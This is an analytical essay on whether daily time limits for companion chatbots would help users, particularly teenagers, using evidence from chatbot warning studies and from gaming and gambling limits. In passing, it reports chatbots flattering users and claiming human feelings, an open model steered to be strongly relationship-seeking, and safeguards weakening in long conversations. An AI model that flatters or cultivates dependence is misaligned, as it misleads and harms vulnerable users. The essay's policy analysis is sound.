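A limit, whether self-chosen or required by law, helps people only if it changes how they spend their time. No published trial appears to have tested this for chatbots, either with a cap on hours or with reminders to take a break. The closest evidence comes from warnings about chatbots' replies and from limits on video games and gambling.

### Warnings inside the chat

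For *Safety Nudges* (2026), Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and claims to have human feelings. They tested it with 45 Americans who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The extension recorded problems without showing them in the first week, then displayed them in the second.

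Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the warnings had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.321). The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The warnings most relevant to companionship were among the less popular. Participants rated 80% of the warnings about overconfidence as helpful, but only 58% of those about flattery and 42% of those about human-like claims.

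Some participants trusted a reply more when the extension did not flag it. A time limit could have a similar side effect if parents assumed that two hours a day was safe.

A break reminder is more demanding than these warnings were, because people have to stop chatting to follow it. ITIF expects most users to ignore such messages, as they do cookie banners. California's SB 243 also pairs break suggestions with reminders that the chatbot is not human, and researchers interviewed by MSUToday (2026) say there isn't strong evidence for the second message. In UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the same researchers say this reminder could sadden people who rely on a companion and, at worst, prompt suicidal thoughts. They cite a young person who died by suicide after writing about wanting to join the chatbot. One case can't show that reminders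 are dangerous, but it is a good reason to test the two messages separately before requiring both.

### China's limits on video games

In November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before and after the rule, using records of seven billion hours of play from games built with Unity, a common development tool. The study counted a player's week as heavy if they played more than four hours a day on six days.

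Heavy play rose from 0.77% to 0.88% of player profiles. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds would matter in practice, so they did not treat this as a real increase. Several countries without the limit, including Belgium and Poland, had larger rises.

The records did not include players' ages, which weakens this result as evidence against time limits. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped all of them from playing heavily, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%. A small rise among adults could have hidden that drop. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

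Most of the Unity data probably came from small developers, while Tencent and other large companies said they were enforcing the rule. Some children may therefore have moved from large games to small ones. The same could happen with chatbots if regulators watched the best-known companies and smaller companion apps ignored the limit.

In September 2021, China cut minors' gaming allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In *Restricting Video Games in China*, Wang (2026) used a national survey to compare high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, who were not restricted. In an earlier draft, Wang estimated that the rule reduced minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day, from an average of 259. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%.

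This is the best evidence that a legal limit can reduce children's time online, but the findings on harm are much less encouraging. Wang found no detectable improvement in grades or physical health, no clear increase in studying, and some signs of worse mental well-being. The survey included fewer than 1,000 people of high-school age in each round, so it could have missed small benefits.

A study with a weaker design found more favourable results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year after the 2021 rule. Among those who scored as addicted at the start, weekly play fell from 3.5 hours to 2.6, and the average addiction score dropped below the cutoff. But the study had no comparison group unaffected by the policy, and people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time anyway.

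### What replaces the lost hours

Whether a limit reduces harm also depends on what people do instead. Three months after the 2021 rule, Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 430 young people who had played for at least two hours a day (*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, 2024). When they wanted to play but couldn't, 59% watched short videos, 38% went out with family or friends and 36% played sports. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the figures don't show how much time went to each activity.

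Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* also found, in a separate analysis of app data, that social media and e-book apps gained users' attention as games lost it. But the survey found a large fall in total internet use, so other apps probably did not replace all the lost gaming time.

A chatbot limit might do more for users' social lives than a games limit. Many popular Chinese games are played in teams, so a child who loses an evening of gaming may also lose an evening with friends. The two-week break from AI slightly increased in-person contact, which gives this some support, although most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

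Evasion and switching to other chatbots could remove much of a time limit's effect. Suppose 100 teenagers each talk to a companion chatbot for four hours a day and a new law allows two. If 15 of them evade the limit and the other 85 move half their lost time to another chatbot, average chatbot use falls by 51 minutes a day instead of 120. If a quarter of those 51 minutes goes to friends and family, the average teenager gains about 13 minutes of company a day.

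### Night-time bans and deposit caps

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. Games disconnected them at midnight, according to *Current Status of Internet Gaming Disorder (IGD) in Japan*. Zendle and colleagues cite an analysis of survey data in which the ban did not seem to reduce playing time. Yang and colleagues write that internet use reportedly fell only in the first two years, and that South Korea abolished the ban as outdated and largely ineffective.

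Total playing time is a poor test of a night-time ban, though. A child who plays from 9 to 11 p.m. instead of midnight to 2 a.m. plays just as long but can get more sleep. If late conversations with chatbots do harm mainly through lost sleep, a night-time ban could help without reducing the total time anyone spends on them. Researchers would have to measure sleep to find out.

From July 2020, online gamblers in Sweden could not set a weekly deposit limit above 5,000 kronor (about €477) with any one operator, and they had to choose a limit on their login time. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) examines betting before and after the change. It can't establish what the rules achieved, because its data come from one operator, with no comparison group, at a time when the pandemic was changing people's habits.

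The Swedish limit applied to each operator separately, so a gambler who deposited 5,000 kronor with one could deposit another 5,000 with the next. California's chatbot limits have the same weakness, and better data would not remove it.

### Six hours under a two-hour limit

Suppose a 15-year-old gets home at four o'clock and uses companion apps from three companies. Each app applies California's default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day.

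| Time | App | Minutes that app has counted today |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 p.m. | A | 60 |
| 5–6 p.m. | B | 60 |
| 6–7 p.m. | C | 60 |
| 7–8 p.m. | A | 120 |
| 8–9 p.m. | B | 120 |
| 9–10 p.m. | C | 120 |

A teenager who switches between apps could talk to chatbots for six hours without a pause while every company complies with the law. Each app's log would show a two-hour break between sessions.

Someone attached to a particular companion may not want to switch to another app when they reach a time limit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who kept reminding a character of their shared history because it kept forgetting. A person who works that hard to preserve one character probably won't accept a different one on another app, but they have a strong reason to get more time on the same app by borrowing an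 adult's account.

Estimates of how many Chinese children used someone else's account to get around gaming limits vary widely. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, 14% said they had used a relative's identity and 3% had rented an account. Wang's draft cites reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts. Zhou and colleagues recruited through teachers, so some children may have hidden what they did. The 15% who admitted breaking the rule had been heavier players than average, accounting for about 19% of the group's earlier playing time. A limit may therefore fail most often with heavy users, the people it is most meant to help.

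Limits could be easier to evade in California, where operators can rely on the age a parent has entered on a device. A child who borrows a parent's phone may appear to be an adult. In Yang and colleagues' study, 45% of the adolescents classed as addicted did not have their own phone.

Parents can also legally lift the limit. A parent who does so to let a child finish an essay may also allow more time for companionship. And anyone with some technical skill can run an open model on their own computer, where no operator tracks their time. That model could be more emotionally engaging than the one they used before, since Kirk and colleagues made an open model strongly relationship-seeking with a single steering vector.

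Time limits would miss some heavy users even if nobody evaded them. In a survey of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that frequency of use and changes in use seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens a chatbot 30 times a day for three minutes each time would stay within both of California's limits.

Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, support time limits and daily caps, but concede that users may find workarounds or move to unregulated providers. ITIF treats evasion as a reason to have no legal limit. The evidence from China supports the first position better, because most children there seem to have complied with a much stricter rule. But China's games companies had to check players' identities, and a limit without such checks could be easier to evade.

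### A shared record of use

A child who uses apps from three operators could exceed a daily limit that each operator tracks separately. The companies could prevent this by sharing a running total for each child. They would need a common way to identify the child and an agreed definition of a minute of use. They would also have to update the total almost immediately, or a child could use two apps at the same time and exceed the limit before either company knew.

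Even if it contained no conversations, such a record could show that a child uses three companion apps, was awake at two in the morning and doubled their use in the week their parents separated. Hackers, lawyers in a custody case or an abusive parent might want that information.

A child's phone could keep the count instead. Each morning it might receive 120 one-minute passes to use on whichever chatbots the child opened. With suitable cryptography, an app could check that a pass was genuine without learning who the child was or which other apps they used. This would protect privacy much better than a central record, but a child who also had a laptop might get a second set of passes unless the devices were linked.

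China's 2021 games rule avoids the problem more simply. According to Wang's app study, companies have to check players against a national identity database, but they don't need to share how long each minor has played, because every game is open to minors only during the same hour. A law that opened companion chatbots to minors only from 5 to 7 p.m. would likewise cap their use at two hours a day, however many companies' chatbots they used. A teenager who needed company at 9 p.m., though, would have to wait until the next day.

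### Losing a companion

A limit can also cause distress. The clearest warnings are cases in which companies suddenly changed or withdrew a companion. Replika removed erotic conversations in early 2023, and many users grieved for partners who no longer seemed the same. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and the company soon restored the model for paying customers.

Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes Mike, who lost his companion, Anne, when the Soulmate app closed in 2023. He said he felt he was losing the love of his life. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion during a lonely year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected, grieved and stopped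 using it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites similar accounts from Replika users.

These accounts show that the distress is real, but not how common it is, because people who weren't distressed had little reason to write about it. They are also better evidence against sudden withdrawal than against a daily limit, since a companion that reaches its daily limit is back the next day with the same personality.

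California's default on memory may be closer to these cases than its time limits are. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) finds that users experience both policy changes and model updates as a sudden break in the relationship. If an operator turned off a chatbot's memory for existing users in July 2027, a teenager could find that their companion of two years no longer remembered them. Operators could reduce the shock by giving several weeks' notice and letting users save their conversations.

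Cutting off a conversation during a crisis is a more serious danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, a million teenagers who reached their limit every day would include 1,500 showing such signs each week, and each of them would be cut off seven times. The number could be higher, since people in distress may talk for longer.

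When a user in crisis reaches the time limit, ending the conversation and opening a new one that offers only crisis support and a direct connection to a human helpline would be safer than letting the original continue. OpenAI has said that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the new conversation would start without the hours of earlier text that may have weakened them. Users might also learn to mention suicide if doing so gave them more time, but a conversation limited to crisis support would offer little to someone who only wanted to keep chatting with a companion.

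### Four ways to stop

A hard stop has the best evidence of reducing use, based on the Chinese survey, but it is also the option most likely to interrupt something important. A warning ten minutes before the end would give people time to finish a conversation and would cost companies almost nothing.

Gradual reduction makes the most sense for people who already use a chatbot heavily when a law takes effect. Someone who talks for four hours a day could cut 30 minutes from that daily total every three weeks and reach two hours nine weeks after the first cut. If chatbot habits fade as quickly as the social media habit that Allcott and colleagues measured, most of the adjustment to one cut would be over before the next. Nobody seems to have compared gradual reduction with an immediate stop among chatbot users.

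A prompt to contact someone addresses displacement more directly than a timer does. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), some users say they cut back by taking up writing, drawing or other hobbies. For those who had become emotionally attached, building real-world relationships helped most. But these people had succeeded in building relationships, which is much harder than reading a prompt. A prompt to ring a friend could also hurt someone who has no friends.

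The evidence is better for limits that people set themselves. In the same social media experiment, Allcott and colleagues gave some participants an app for setting their own daily limits, and any changes took effect only the next day. Over 12 weeks, those participants used the six services about 22 minutes a day less than people without the app, a reduction of about 16%. The delay is worth copying for chatbots because it stops someone from raising the limit late at night to keep talking.
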